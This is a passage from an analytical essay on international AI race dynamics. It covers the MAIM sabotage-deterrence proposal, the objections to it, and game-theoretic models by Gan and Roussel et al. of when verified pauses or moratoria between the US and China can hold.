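A follower can also try to stop the leader's AI project without starting a war. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed that threats of sabotage could maintain the balance between the United States and China. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw its rival heading for superintelligence would begin with covert interference, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may be the default.

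MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a rival's project, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat can therefore work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states have better ways to check on each other.

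The most common objection is that nobody would know when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis adds that the plan is partly circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

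Hendrycks and his colleagues would set the threshold for an attack at fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But automation is arriving gradually. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, and no rival had attacked. It isn't obvious why 60 or 80 per cent would provoke an attack.

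A developer could also limit the effect of attacks by spreading its training over many sites, putting data centres underground or rebuilding them afterwards. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take money away from research. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence will probably be temporary anyway, because chips and algorithms keep improving.

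Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates this danger, and that a known ladder of responses is safer than an improvised attack. This is a good reason to discuss the ladder in advance, but the most severe responses would be just as dangerous, and the country that is ahead may ignore a threat that its rival would be afraid to carry out.

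Finally, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. If superintelligence were worth 100 to the leader and trying took resources worth 10, the leader would give up only if it thought sabotage was at least 90 per cent likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still be useful, since it could push the leader towards less risky methods and would force it to spend resources on protection.

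### Whether sabotage can pull the leader back

Sabotage can restore the balance only if it works faster than the gap grows. Suppose the follower decides to act when the gap reaches a certain size, and the lead becomes decisive when the gap is eight times as large, which is three doublings later. With p at 1.5, those doublings take at most about six years if capability doubles every year, but at most about six months if it doubles every month. In that time the follower has to notice the gap, agree on a response and carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider long enough. Abecassis thinks it might be too short for any response.

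Sabotage also has to be large to slow the leader much. Under Gan's square-root rule, an attack that destroyed 11 per cent of the leader's chips would slow its research by less than 6 per cent. To slow American research to the pace of a rival with equally good models but a seventh of the compute, an attacker would have to destroy about 86 per cent of American chips.

The leader can also retaliate. In exercises that Abecassis describes, teams playing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. If both sides lose the same share of their chips, their relative pace doesn't change. The follower may still benefit if it can keep copying at the same rate, because in the formula G* = (v − a)/δ, halving both sides' research speeds halves the gap at which the follower settles. Sabotage is therefore more useful for giving imitation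 time to work than for closing the gap directly.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a supporter of MAIM counted stealing model weights as a kind of sabotage because it also narrows the gap between rivals. Theft destroys nothing, so it is less likely than other sabotage to start a war, but a fast-moving leader would soon be ahead again.

Other researchers would rather reduce the follower's fear. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter conflict through greater resilience, without disrupting American progress in AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In the earlier example, a state that could keep its later chance of winning at 40 per cent would have no reason to attack.

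### Gan's agreement game

A leader could also try to solve the commitment problem by agreeing to a pause that its rival can check. Gan models this as a game in which each country either pauses or secretly advances. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and control of the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

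| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

For example, a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each side. Both sides prefer this to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Monitoring changes this if it reveals a secret advance while the other side can still respond. The other side then restarts its own programme, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. If monitors would detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and w is the number of months in which a response still helps, the chance of timely detection is

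1 − e^(−mw)

So if w is shorter, m has to be higher. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 that it gains from a pause compared with a race. Both conditions hold if

ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≤ m ≤ 1.5/27

which requires w to be at least 6.9 months.

For a follower that cheats, w is the time it needs to catch the paused leader. At the start, w is 12 months, but Gan assumes both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause. A follower that begins to cheat later has more compute, so it closes the same gap in less time.

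| Month of the pause | Months to catch the leader | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

Cooperation is possible until month 18.9, when w, the time left to respond, falls to 6.9 months. In Powell's argument power itself shifts, but here the capability gap stays the same and only w shrinks, so someone watching only the gap would see no warning.

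An agreement can last longer if it also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research. This makes a catastrophe less likely while both sides comply, so cooperation is worth more and remains possible until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. Cooperation still hasn't broken down at that point, but the game no longer applies because the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not agree even at the start.

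### Why near-equal rivals get the least warning

A lead gives the leader time, because a cheating follower has to close the gap before it can get ahead. In Gan's main example the follower also relies heavily on copying, which slows down as the gap closes. A follower that makes most of its progress through its own research doesn't slow down this way and benefits more from extra chips.

| Follower or rival | Months to respond at the start | Cooperation possible until |
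|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, own research at 13% of the leader's pace | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| Six months behind, own research at 42% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| Six months behind, equal compute | 4.4 | Never |
| Level, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | Month 12.4 |
| Level, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |

If the two countries are exactly level, any secret advance puts the country that cheats ahead at once. The other has time to respond only if a small lead isn't yet decisive.

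China's share of AI compute suggests a research pace of about 37 per cent of America's. Interpolating between Gan's cases, an agreement with such a follower would hold for only about four months at the assumed monitoring cost, instead of nearly 19. Cheaper monitoring matters more for this pair than for Gan's original pair. Halving the cost cuts the necessary response time to about three and a half months and would allow even a follower with equal compute to reach an agreement.

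Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so none of these dates is a forecast. If the leader kept 55 per cent of control in a race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from the pause, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. The game also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival passes it, although in Gan's simulation the leader can restart and still finish first. Even when cooperation is possible, both sides may race because each expects the other to.

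A high risk of catastrophe can make cooperation harder. In Gan's underlying scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent risk, compared with 40 per cent in the game. At 80 per cent, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and cooperation becomes possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

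### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In Gan's game, a country always gains by advancing if nobody is monitoring it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states have a reason to pause even without monitoring. Winning safely is worth 1, and a state that loses a winner-take-all race gets nothing. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which reduces both states' payoffs by C.

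Take two level rivals and little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82 per cent, and its expected payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, in which case each state prefers to pause as long as the other does. For a state to pause while its rival races, C would have to be about 8.9.

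The result comes from assuming that losing control is much worse for a state than losing to its rival, and can even outweigh the benefit of winning. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a disaster is no worse than defeat by a hated enemy, which corresponds to a C of zero, where both states race. Root (2026) also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

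An unstable balance would make such a moratorium harder to keep. Suppose one state's lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause. The follower then has a 12 per cent chance, which it could raise to 38 per cent by racing, so it pauses only if C is above about 3.6. If both states put C at 2, they could keep to a moratorium while level, but not once one of them had this large a lead.

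Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the creation of public AI safety institutes. Stronger signs have followed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. This evidence comes mainly from researchers, companies and Western publics, but a moratorium also depends on how the Chinese leadership weighs losing control against defeat.

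In the model, states can race or pause but not attack. A state that feared a loss of control enough to pause alone would also have a strong reason to sabotage a rival that kept going.
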